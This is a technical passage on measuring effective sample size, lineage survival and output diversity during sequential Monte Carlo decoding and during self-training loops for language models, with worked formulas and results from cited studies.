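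Under some regularity conditions, keeping ordinary ESS above a fixed share of N limits the error of estimated averages in SMC. Huggins and Roy needed a stricter measure, one over the largest weight, to guarantee that a single particle drawn at the end approximately follows the right distribution. A training loop is closer to the second case because the developer wants good samples rather than an average, so the stricter measure is worth recording. Like ordinary ESS, however, it does not account for what the answers contain.

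Elvira and colleagues wanted a measure that would rise when samples lie farther apart. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, propose one for samplers that use several proposal distributions at once:

effective number of proposals = 1 / Σ (v² · ρ)

The sum runs over the proposals. For each one, v is the total normalised weight of its samples and ρ is its redundancy. For each sample in a proposal, the total weight of all the samples near it is divided by the part that comes from its own proposal. ρ is the average of these ratios, with a cap of 1/v. If five equally weighted proposals all cover the same region, v is 0.2 and ρ is about 5 for each, so the result is 1/(5 × 0.04 × 5) = 1.

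The test of the measure used a two-dimensional target with five peaks and 500 samples from each proposal. The first three measures below are fractions of the total number of samples.

| Arrangement of proposals | ESS | Perplexity | One over largest weight | Effective number of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, each on its own peak | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Five, all on one peak | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
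| Six, in two groups of three | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 2.0 |

The effective sample size (ESS) barely changed when four of the five peaks no longer had any proposals. The reciprocal of the largest weight, supposedly the strictest of the three measures, was highest for this collapsed arrangement.

In a second test, Mousavi and Elvira started 50 proposals from a collapsed arrangement and moved some of them whenever a diagnostic fell below a threshold. With ESS as the trigger, the sampler moved proposals 22 times on average and reached 4.75 of the five peaks. With the new measure, it moved them 1.15 times and reached 4.90. The second version also moved the most redundant proposals, so better timing may explain only part of the improvement.

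The measure doesn't transfer directly to a loop with one language model, because the model is a single proposal. A simple adaptation is to label each answer with its solution method, add up the weights for each method, and apply the ESS formula to the totals. The six accepted answers to the odd-numbers problem have an ESS of 6, but their methods have shares of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, which gives an effective number of 2.6 methods. This number depends on accurate labels, and deciding whether two proofs use the same method is much harder than measuring the distance between points on a plane.

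### Computing ESS for one round

With a pass/fail check, all accepted answers have equal weight and all rejected ones have zero, so ESS is the number of accepted answers. If none pass, the formula divides by zero. The developer should record that prompt's ESS as 0, because leaving the prompt out would inflate the average.

The developer should also calculate ESS separately for each prompt. Chaudhry's selected data from the counting task would have a pooled ESS of 7,961, but the hard prompts averaged only 17.5 accepted answers each, compared with about 112 for the others.

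Best-of-n needs a different calculation, because a single winner always has an ESS of 1, whatever the other answers were like. A more informative method is to draw a pool of more than n answers and weight each one by its chance of winning if n answers were picked from the pool at random. For a pool of N answers, ranked from worst to best, the answer at rank i wins with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

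where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the groups in which the other n − 1 members all rank lower. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same weights to estimate the expected reward of the best of k answers, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses them to calculate best-of-N's average reward rank exactly instead of by simulation.

With eight answers and n = 4, there are 70 possible groups. The top answer wins 35 of them, and the next four win 20, 10, 4 and 1. The bottom three can never win. Hence

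ESS = 70² / (35² + 20² + 10² + 4² + 1²) = 4,900 / 1,742 ≈ 2.8

When answers have the same score, the developer can average their weights. With a 0-or-1 score and six correct answers, this gives each correct answer a weight of 1/6 and brings the ESS back to 6.

The weights also show how much each method depends on individual answers. Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the absolute value of the quantity of interest before applying the formula. Setting that quantity to 1 for answers that use a particular method and 0 for all others gives an ESS for that method alone. Suppose the two n² answers in the pool of eight rank first and fourth. Together they win 39 of the 70 groups, but the first-ranked answer wins 35 of those, so the method's ESS is only 39²/(35² + 4²) = 1.2 and its place in the training data depends almost entirely on that answer.

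For large pools, the ESS of best-of-n becomes a fixed fraction of the pool. An answer at reward quantile u has a relative weight of n · u^(n−1). Averaged over all quantiles from 0 to 1, this weight is 1 and its square is n²/(2n − 1). ESS divided by N is the squared average weight over the average squared weight:

ESS / N = (2n − 1) / n²

The same result follows from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), which derives the chi-square divergence of best-of-n, the variance of these relative weights, as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Adding 1 and taking the reciprocal gives the ESS fraction.

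For n = 4 the fraction is 7/16, or about 0.44. It is lower in small pools, at 0.35 for a pool of eight and 0.43 for a pool of 64. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports similar weights across 3,973 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. ESS fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to roughly 25 at N = 256 and 10 at N = 512. The formula predicts 31 and 16, so it is a reasonable guide to the size of the drop even at extreme settings.

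The SMC threshold of one half has no special meaning here. The fraction is 0.56 for best-of-3 and 0.44 for best-of-4, so the rule would flag every best-of-4 run and no best-of-3 run, regardless of what the answers contained.

### Per-round and cumulative ESS

The per-round fraction compares the selected answers with the model that just produced them. Each round ranks a fresh set of answers, so best-of-4 gives 0.44 every time, even if the model now uses only one method and the reward model ranks its answers by small differences in wording.

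Cumulative ESS uses the base model as a fixed reference. It weights the base model's answers by how much more or less common they have become since the start. Since t exact rounds of best-of-n amount to one round of best-of-n^t, the cumulative fraction is (2m − 1)/m² with m = n^t. For n = 4:

| Round | Per-round fraction | Cumulative fraction | Base-model answers needed for a cumulative ESS of 100 |
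|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 830 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.008 | 12,800 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.002 | 51,200 |

The cumulative fraction is smaller than the product of the per-round fractions because the same high-scoring answers gain weight every round. After three rounds at 0.44, the cumulative fraction is 0.03, while the product is 0.08.

Under a pass/fail check, per-round ESS can rise as the model narrows. Suppose a model gives 64 answers to a prompt and 19 pass, using three different methods. Two rounds later, 58 pass, all using one method, so ESS has roughly tripled from 19 to 58. Improvements unrelated to reasoning can also raise ESS. Chaudhry's model passed more often after one refit, perhaps partly because it had learned to finish and format its answers. With 192 draws per prompt, its average ESS would rise from about 82 to between 98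 and 104.

Finite sampling can narrow a model even when the filter accepts everything. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows that replacing a population with N random samples from itself removes an average of 1/N of its diversity. This figure is exact when diversity is measured as the chance that two random answers use different methods. If each round trained on eight accepted answers to a prompt and the next model reproduced their proportions exactly, that chance would fall by an average of almost half over five rounds, while ESS stayed at its maximum of 8.

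Cumulative ESS falls sharply when one kind of answer takes over but hardly changes when a rare kind disappears. Suppose half of the base model's correct answers use pairing, a third use the n² rule and a sixth use plain addition. If plain addition disappears and the other two methods keep their proportions, the cumulative ESS fraction, calculated over methods, is still 0.83. If pairing replaces both of the others, it is 0.5. The developer needs to know each method's share to notice either loss.

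### Estimating cumulative ESS for a real model

The table describes an ideal refit. To measure cumulative ESS for an actual model, the developer would sample answers from the base model and weight each by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the base model. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that small shifts in token probabilities accumulate this way until a few samples can dominate the total.

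Suppose fine-tuning changes the log-probability of each token by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a change of roughly 10% in the token's probability. Over 500 tokens, the ESS fraction is about exp(−500 × 0.1²), or 0.7%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 29%. These shifts might reflect only a preference for different connecting words, so a very low cumulative ESS does not show that the model has lost any methods.

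The estimate is also unreliable when the true value is low. The estimated effective sample size is never below 1, so with 64 answers the estimated fraction is at least 0.016, which is eight times the true fraction after five rounds of best-of-4. A small sample will also usually miss the rare answers with very large weights, so the weights in the sample will be more even than the weights overall.

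Training systems often avoid highly variable weights by capping extreme values or by working with individual tokens. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes token-level correction as standard practice because whole-sequence weights vary so much. Both approaches can stabilise training, but an ESS calculated from capped or token-level weights does not measure how far whole answers have moved from the base model.

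The KL divergence is easier to estimate, because it averages the logarithms of the ratios, which are much less extreme. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the bound

ESS / N ≤ exp(−KL)

The developer can estimate the divergence of the current model from the base model by sampling answers from the current model and averaging the log-ratio of current to base probability. The exponential of the negative divergence is an upper bound on the cumulative effective sample size (ESS), as a fraction of the number of samples. Three rounds of best-of-4 give a divergence of 3.17 nats, so the bound is 0.042, compared with an exact fraction of 0.031. A low bound shows that cumulative ESS is low, but ESS can also be low when the bound is high.

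### ESS in reinforcement learning

Some RL systems already report an ESS, but they calculate it from other weights. *DARE* (2026) estimates how difficult each prompt is for the current model, using weights to correct for the fact that older versions of the model produced the stored answers. It uses ESS as Kong intended, to judge how far a weighted estimate can be trusted, and falls back on a separate predictor if the ESS is too low. On 200 held-out prompts with eight answers each, the average error was lowest, at 0.189, with a cut-off of 3. It was 0.219 with a cut-off of 1. With a cut-off of 5 it was 0.250, because the stricter rule rejected more than half of the estimates.

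Such an ESS can stay high during a serious failure. *ScienceIDE* (2026) describes an RL run on scientific software tasks in which the reward collapsed while ESS stayed between 95.0% and 97.8% of its maximum. That ESS measured whether the program generating the answers and the program training the model assigned similar probabilities to those answers. They did, so the collapse had another cause. A team that sees a high ESS on its training dashboard should check which weights it was computed from before drawing any conclusion about diversity.

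### Evidence from decoding

The most direct tests of effective sample size on language models come from decoding, where sequential Monte Carlo selects among a fixed model's unfinished answers.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (*Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, ICML 2026) used SMC to favour answers to which the model assigns high probability. Their method reached 80.6% accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They found that a low minimum ESS, as a fraction of the number of particles, strongly predicted failure, while the choice of resampling scheme mattered little. Hard problems may cause both a low ESS and a wrong answer, so the finding supports using ESS as a warning sign but doesn't show that raising it would help.

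Using the minimum is important because ESS returns to its maximum after every resampling step. *Power-SMC* (2026) resamples when ESS falls below half the number of particles. With 64 particles, an average of only about 14 distinct ancestors remain after resampling, although the equal weights give an ESS of 64. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold with a default of four particles. If one particle holds nearly all the weight, one resampling step can leave four copies of it, with an ESS of 4.

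In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how well theory predicts the performance of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). One of their two criteria is the chi-square divergence between the ideal distribution of partial answers and the distribution implied by an imperfect reward model. Weighting samples from the second distribution to match the first would give an ESS fraction of 1/(1 + chi-square divergence).

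The first test of the theory used short stories of 64 tokens, for which the ideal distribution was known. Even at this length, the probability ratios varied too much to estimate the chi-square divergence, so the test used KL divergence instead. Across 50 variants of the task, sampling error was larger when the divergence was larger, as the theory predicts.

On ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how extreme the reward model's scores were and often found the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy at larger estimated chi-square divergences. They suspect that more extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. Solving a problem takes only one correct solution, so accuracy can improve even when the sample represents the full range of solutions less well.

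Neither Wang and colleagues nor Golowich and colleagues tested a training loop. A collapse during decoding spoils at most one answer, because the model is unchanged and the next problem starts with fresh samples. In training, the next round samples from the narrowed model, which may no longer produce a kind of solution that did not matter for earlier accuracy but is needed for a harder problem. The ICML result is a good reason to record the lowest ESS for each prompt as well as the average, but it does not establish a threshold for stopping a training run.

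## Tracking which answers leave descendants

Users of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can detect the loss of original particles by recording the parent of every new particle. A language model's answers have no exact parents, but a developer can still record which kinds of answer enter each training set and which of those kinds reappear in the next round.

### A family tree of six particles

Suppose six particles go through four resampling steps, and a program notes each new particle's parent by its position in the previous population.

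| Step | Parents of the six new particles | Original particles they descend from | Lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The six particles have equal weights after every step, so the effective sample size (ESS) stays at 6 while the number of lineages falls from six to one. No single step looks drastic. Even the last one, which removes the only surviving descendant of particle 4, keeps the other five particles.

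Traced backwards through the table, the six final particles have five parents, three grandparents, two great-grandparents and one original ancestor. In *Path storage in the particle filter*, Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013) call this kind of ancestry a tree, with a "trunk" that is the single line shared by all survivors and a "crown" that is the branching part nearer the present. Any estimate about the period covered by the trunk uses only one path, however many particles there are at the end.

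### How soon lineages merge

Jacob and colleagues studied how much memory it takes to store such a tree. They prove that the common ancestor of all N particles lies, on average, at most a constant times N log N steps back, however long the run. The proof assumes multinomial resampling, the independent weighted draws used in the boat example, and weights that stay between fixed limits. The constant grows as the weights are allowed to vary more, which Jacob and colleagues consider unrealistic because more variable weights should make lineages merge sooner. The dependence on N was accurate in their simulations.

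Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2019) show in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* that, as N grows, the family tree of a small sample of particles approaches Kingman's coalescent, a random tree from population genetics in which every pair of lineages merges at the same rate. Under multinomial resampling, the average chance that two particles have the same parent is 1/ESS, with ESS measured just before the resampling step. With 64 equally weighted particles, that chance is 1 in 64 per step, so the most recent common ancestor of two particles is about 64 steps back. For ten particles, it is about 115 steps back. If uneven weights reduce ESS to 16 at each step, these figures fall to about 16 and 29.

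ESS before resampling therefore indicates how fast lineages are merging. It gives no information about how many are left.

The theorem of Koskela and colleagues also requires bounded weights and moves that can take a particle from any state to any other with broadly similar probability. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (Brown, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) proves the same limit under simpler conditions. It also extends the result to low-variance schemes such as systematic resampling, where a particle with an expected 2.3 copies always gets two or three. For the same weights, lineages merge more slowly under these schemes. When the weights are exactly equal, systematic resampling gives every particle one copy, so no lineage is lost.

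Ordinary sampling from a language model doesn't offer that choice, because the answers in the next round are independent draws from the refitted model. This makes the random part of the loop multinomial. The theorems also fit a training loop only loosely. A pass/fail check gives wrong answers a weight of zero, which violates the lower limit on the weights. The results also describe large populations over many steps, whereas a run may have eight accepted answers to a prompt and five rounds, so formulas for small numbers are more useful there.

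### Counting lineages during decoding

Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, counted surviving lineages in language models directly. They studied decoding, without any training, in diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time. The sampler runs 16 particles, each a partly filled-in answer. After each block of 32 positions, it weights the particles and resamples them if ESS is below the usual threshold of one half.

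Their proof that ESS cannot count lineages is short. Label each particle with the original particle it descends from. ESS depends only on the weights, and the same weights are compatible with any number of different labels from 1 to N. After one multinomial resampling step, the expected number of surviving lineages is

Σ [1 − (1 − w)^N]

where the sum runs over the lineages and w is the total weight of each. With 16 particles of equal weight and different origins, the result is 10.3. One resampling step removes more than a third of the lineages, and ESS is 16 both before and after it.

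Equal weights are the best case, because any inequality lowers the sum. Even with equal weights, five resampling steps in a row would leave between four and five of the 16 lineages. In the experiments on grade-school mathematics, where the weights were uneven, ordinary resampling left between 9.1 and 11.7 of the 16 particles without offspring each time.

To reduce this loss, Ahmadi and colleagues replaced multinomial resampling with Chopthin, an existing algorithm that splits heavy particles and randomly removes light ones but lets the survivors keep unequal weights, up to a ratio of about 5.8 to 1. Before each resampling decision, they also raised any smaller weights to a sixteenth of the largest weight. The baseline was the method of Luo and colleagues, which weights particles by the model's own confidence. In the table below, coverage is the percentage of problems with at least one correct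 answer among the 16, and accuracy is the percentage solved when a reward model picks one of them. Each cell gives the baseline first and the new method second.

| Model and benchmark | Surviving lineages of 16 | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, MATH-500 | 2.71 → 6.98 | 54.2 → 63.6 | 49.0 → 52.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 5.21 → 10.04 | 90.8 → 94.2 | 88.2 → 90.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5, HumanEval (code) | 2.96 → 7.79 | 50.0 → 59.8 | 48.2 → 56.1 |
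| LLaDA-1.5, MBPP (code) | 10.36 → 13.45 | 55.6 → 58.7 | 49.8 → 50.6 |
| Dream-7B, MATH-500 | 1.55 → 5.37 | 44.2 → 58.8 | 41.8 → 46.8 |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 1.06 → 4.36 | 78.5 → 89.9 | 78.2 → 86.7 |
| Dream-7B, HumanEval (code) | 1.33 → 4.65 | 49.4 → 75.0 | 48.8 → 67.1 |
| Dream-7B, MBPP (code) | 1.88 → 5.90 | 62.2 → 70.8 | 59.8 → 62.0 |

Four more comparisons on the mathematics problems included an external reward model in the weights. Coverage gains were smaller, at 1.8 to 5.0 points, and accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.2 points. Across all twelve comparisons, the evidence is stronger for coverage, where eleven of the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, than for accuracy, where six do.

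Whether keeping more lineages helped depended on the rule for choosing the final answer. When the sampler returned the answer with the highest model confidence, Dream-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 70.6%. The extra lineages mostly have low probability under the model, so this rule tends not to select them.

A lineage count can be higher or lower than the count of distinct answers. Under the baseline, LLaDA-1.5 ended MBPP problems with 10.4 lineages but only 5.9 distinct outputs, because separate lineages produced the same program. On MATH-500 it had 2.7 lineages and 6.9 distinct outputs, because particles with a shared beginning diverged later. More lineages also do not guarantee more coverage. On GSM8K, systematic resampling alone raised the number of surviving lineages from 5.2 to 6.2 but left coverage at 90.8%.

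Ahmadi and colleagues' program saved every list of parents, so they could replay the runs and check how ordinary resampling would have treated the lineages that ended in a correct answer. On 87% of the GSM8K problems that LLaDA-1.5 solved with the new method, at least one such lineage would have had a more than 50% chance of being deleted at some point. This figure overstates the risk of losing every correct answer to a problem, because it tracks only the correct lineage most at risk, and others may have been safe. But it does show that a low weight midway through an answer is weak evidence that the answer will be wrong.

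That reason for protecting low-weight particles applies less to training, because the scorer sees finished answers. The record-keeping applies better, since a developer who saves the composition of every training set can also find the round in which a method disappeared.

### Drift when answers are copied exactly

Population geneticists describe random loss with the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that a model retrained on samples of its own output follows this process exactly if each refit reproduces the proportions in its training data. The usual measure of diversity here is heterozygosity, the probability that two randomly chosen answers are of different kinds:

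H = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of each kind. For the three methods in the odd-numbers problem, with shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, H is 0.61.

Suppose that M accepted answers to a prompt form its training set, and the next model copies their proportions. Two answers from the next model then trace back to the same training example with probability 1/M, in which case they must be of the same kind. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the previous model, which differ with probability H. Each round therefore multiplies expected heterozygosity by 1 − 1/M, and after t rounds

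expected H = H₀ · (1 − 1/M)^t

With M = 8, the value for the odd-numbers problem would fall from 0.61 to about 0.31 in five rounds. When weights are equal, 1/M is the chance that two answers share a parent, which also sets the rate of Kingman's coalescent.

| Accepted answers per prompt (M) | Heterozygosity left after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Chance that a method with a 5% share is absent from one training set |
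|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51% | 26% | 66% |
| 16 | 72% | 52% | 44% |
| 32 | 85% | 73% | 19% |
| 64 | 92% | 85% | 4% |

The last column shows the risk for a single round, but the risk accumulates over rounds. With 64 accepted answers, a method that starts at 5% has roughly a 36% chance of disappearing by the fifth round, because in many runs its share first falls to 2% or 3% and the next sample then misses it. Expected heterozygosity has dropped by only 8% by then. Like cumulative ESS, it changes little when a rare method is lost.

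Drift has no preferred direction, so a method's expected share stays where it started, and the chance that it eventually displaces all the others equals its current share. Drift can therefore be invisible in figures pooled across prompts. If a thousand prompts all start with an even split between two methods, about half will lean toward each method after a few rounds. The overall split stays near 50:50 while most prompts lose variety. Computing H for each prompt and then averaging reveals the loss.

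The right value of M depends on what is being copied. For a method tied to one problem, such as the n² rule, M is closest to the number of accepted answers to that prompt. For a habit that appears across many prompts, such as proof by contradiction, it is closer to the size of the whole training set. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, a hard prompt with 17 accepted answers would lose about 6% of its heterozygosity per round under exact copying, while a habit sampled across all 7,961 examples would lose about 0.01%. In best-of-n with one winner per prompt, M is 1, so an exact copier would give a single answer to each prompt from the next round on. A lightly fine-tuned language model does not memorise its training set this way, so the formula greatly overstates the loss in that case.

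### Learners that smooth or sharpen

Real networks do not copy their training data exactly. Gilestro repeatedly retrained several small networks on data whose true distribution was known, measured how far each departed from the Wright–Fisher prediction, and found departures in opposite directions.

Two sequence generators, one a recurrent network and the other feedforward, smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to items that had never appeared in their training data. They therefore lost diversity more slowly than expected from drift alone. An image generator sharpened the distribution by concentrating on the most common kinds of image. Gilestro trained this generator on handwritten digits in thirty varieties (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), then retrained a fresh copy on each generation's output. After fifteen generations, it drew only one variety. Adding one adjustable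 term to the copying step reproduced each pattern. The term was a small rate of random mutation for smoothing and a temperature below 1 for sharpening.

Smoothing can distort the original distribution: the sequence networks also retained spurious items, and a network can retain every kind of item in badly wrong proportions. Gilestro found that counting surviving kinds overstated how well these networks preserved the distribution, and instead used the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model, which penalises missing coverage.

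These loops had no reward filter, and the language-model experiments in the same work concern merging fine-tuned models rather than this bias. The developer therefore has to measure whether a given language model smooths or sharpens when refit on its own accepted answers. Some smoothing is likely, since a language model normally gives every continuation at least a tiny probability. A lost method can in principle return, unlike a lost lineage in SMC. But a method with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will appear among 64 samples only about 6% of the time, and it gets no direct training in the rounds when it doesn't appear.

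### Chance leads that grow

Under drift, a method that gains a lead by luck is as likely to lose ground in the next round as to gain more. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, argue that reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward instead makes such leads grow. Their analysis concerns GRPO and similar algorithms. The reward is the same for every correct answer, so the objective does not favour any particular mix of them. But a method that appears more often among the sampled answers receives more upward updates. If the policy has one adjustable score per method, the expected change per update in the log-ratio of two correct methods is

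η · A · K · (p₁ − p₂)

Here η is the learning rate, A is the size of the reward signal for a correct answer, K is the number of samples, and p₁ and p₂ are the current probabilities of the two methods. The change favours the more common method and grows as the gap between p₁ and p₂ widens. Updates stop when every sampled answer is correct, since they then all score the same.

Lochab and colleagues checked this in a small artificial problem with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. The output that started with the highest probability came to dominate. When all three started with equal probability, a chance imbalance in the samples determined which one dominated.

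The evidence from language models comes from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics with a version of GRPO that gives rarer correct answers more weight. Their average pass@64 over five benchmarks was 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Average pass@1 was 2.0 points lower for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. The share of a correct solution's equations that appeared in none of the other correct solutions rose from 0.182 to 0.215. These results fit the proposed mechanism, but they don't show that chance leads caused the original loss of diversity, because nobody tracked individual methods while these models were trained.

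The same thing may happen in filtered fine-tuning if training stops early. An exact refit leaves the ratio between correct methods unchanged, but an unfinished one may not. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable score per method and uses method A 40% of the time, uses method B 10% of the time and gives a wrong answer otherwise. The accepted answers are 80% A and 20% B, which is the same 4 to 1 ratio as before filtering. Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to the gap between the target and current probabilities, which is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the ratio to 5.4 to 1. Training to convergence would bring it back to 4 to 1, but if the developer stops early and samples the next round from this model, the new training data will include the distortion. The size of the effect could be quite different in a language model, because it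 shares its weights across methods and prompts.

Amplification also complicates the test with different random seeds, because a learner that amplifies chance leads should favour different methods in different runs, just as drift does. The speed of the loss helps to distinguish amplification from drift. If average heterozygosity within prompts falls clearly faster than (1 − 1/M)^t under a fixed pass/fail check, finite sampling cannot fully explain the loss.

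### What to log

The basic record has one entry per training example. It should contain

- the prompt, the full answer and an identifier for the sampled answer it came from;
- the round and the model checkpoint that produced it;
- the sampling settings, the score and the version of the verifier;
- the cluster of methods to which the answer belongs, and how many times the example was repeated in training.

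Developers need to log rejected answers in the same way as accepted ones. Otherwise, when a method disappears from the accepted answers, they cannot tell whether the model stopped producing it or the verifier stopped accepting it.

The developer can use these entries to compute each cluster's share of the samples, the accepted answers and the training set for every prompt and round. The point where a cluster drops out narrows down the cause.

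| Where the method disappears | What to check |
|---|---|
| The last training set contained it, but no new sample uses it | The refit, or too few samples |
| New samples use it, but none pass | The verifier, or real mistakes in those answers |
| Some answers pass, but none enter the training set | Strength of selection, removal of duplicates, or a limit on answers per prompt |

Some clusters will vanish from the samples even if the model does not change. A cluster that makes up 5% of a model's answers will be absent from 64 samples 4% of the time, so a developer who follows 1,000 such clusters should expect nearly 40 to be missing in any round. This number is hard to estimate for rare clusters because their true shares are uncertain. It is simpler to compare the number of clusters that vanish with the number that appear. If the model has stayed the same and each round has the same number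 of samples, the two numbers should be equal on average. If more clusters persistently vanish than appear, the model has narrowed.

The developer can also use the log to check whether the learner smooths or sharpens. This means comparing each cluster's share of the training examples for a prompt, which the log records exactly, with its share of accepted answers to that prompt in the next round. Suppose pairing makes up 75% of the training examples for a large group of prompts. If the model copies faithfully and both methods pass the check equally often, pairing should average 75% of the next accepted answers to those prompts. An average of 85% would point to sharpening or amplification, and 65% to smoothing. Sampling noise largely cancels out in an average over many prompts.

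This tracking depends on the cluster labels. If a new version of the labelling model splits one cluster into two, the log will falsely record the arrival of a new cluster, so the developer should relabel old rounds whenever the labelling changes.

### Why ancestry stops at the model's weights

The log records which model wrote each training example, but it cannot show which training examples led to a new answer, because they all changed the same weights. If the model uses pairing for the odd-numbers problem in round three, it may have learned this from an accepted answer to the same prompt in round two, from a similar answer about even numbers, or from a textbook it was trained on before the first round, and usually all three contributed.

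One could define a parent as a training example without which the answer would not have appeared. Testing this requires removing each candidate parent separately, and retraining and sampling again each time. The result is a change in the answer's probability, so parentage in this sense is a matter of degree. If the training set has two nearly identical examples, removing either one may change almost nothing, although removing both would matter. The effects of separate examples therefore need not add up to their combined effect.

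Descent between clusters is a workable substitute, provided the developer treats it as a convention. Calling this round's pairing answers descendants of last round's shows that the method persisted but not why it did. To learn part of the reason, the developer can leave the accepted answers for a random few percent of prompts out of the training set, while still sampling answers to those prompts every round. Any change in the mix of methods on these prompts must have come through the shared weights. If they lose as much variety as the trained prompts, the model is mostly spreading habits from prompt to prompt, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiments, and collecting more accepted answers per prompt is unlikely to help much. If only the trained prompts lose variety, the loss comes mainly from the examples for each prompt, and the number of accepted answers per prompt is the first thing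 to increase.

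## Measuring diversity in the model's outputs

For the log of clusters, a person or a capable judge model has to label each answer by method. Other measures take less work, and each detects a different kind of variety. Two answers to the odd-numbers problem can both use pairing but share few words, and answers that use different methods can share most of their words. In a training loop, the kind of variety most worth protecting is usually route diversity, which is variety in methods of solution or lines of argument.

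### Token entropy

At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability p. Token entropy measures how evenly these probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p · log p

Token entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens each have a probability of one half. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calculates the probabilities at the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. Changing the temperature therefore changes the entropy even if the model stays the same. Measuring entropy takes almost no extra compute, because generating text already requires these probabilities.

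Developers usually average entropy over all tokens, and the average is hard to interpret. *DLER* (2025) reports that in three reasoning models only a small fraction of tokens had high entropy. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens. Ten of them determine the method and have an entropy of 0.69 each, and the other 490 have an entropy of 0.05 each. The average is 0.063. If training makes the model always choose the same method, the average falls to 0.049. It also falls to 0.049 if the choice of method stays as varied as before and the entropy of the other tokens drops to 0.036.

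Token entropy can fall harmlessly. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an RL experiment in which average token entropy collapsed because routine tokens became nearly certain. The entropy of the model's strategies stayed high and was associated with better validation accuracy. A fall in token entropy is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model has lost methods, but it is a reason to check other measures.

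### Distinct n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest lexical measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat more phrases by chance, so their distinct-n is lower. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing instead by the number of different n-grams that random draws of the same length would produce. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) averages EAD over n-grams of one to five tokens.

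These measures need only the text and detect stock phrases and repetition, but they also rise whenever a model rewords the same solution. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied DIVER, a form of RL that adds a bonus for varied wording or equations. About 81% of the rise in textual diversity between training steps 25 and 100 came from greater variation among solutions that used the same method.

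### Embedding distance and the Vendi score

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score close to 1. Averaging this distance over all pairs of answers to a prompt measures their diversity. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, which a small embedding model can handle quickly.

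The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, the developer arranges the cosines in a K × K table, divides every entry by K and finds the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ · log λ)

The score is 1 if all answers are identical and K if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between this score and embedding distance is not independent confirmation when both use the same embeddings.

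Suppose half of the answers use pairing and half use the n² rule, with identical wording within each half. If the cosine similarity between the two groups is 0, the Vendi score is 2. Now suppose the similarity is 0.9 because both groups restate the problem and format the result in the same way. The score drops to 1.22, although the model still uses both methods equally often.

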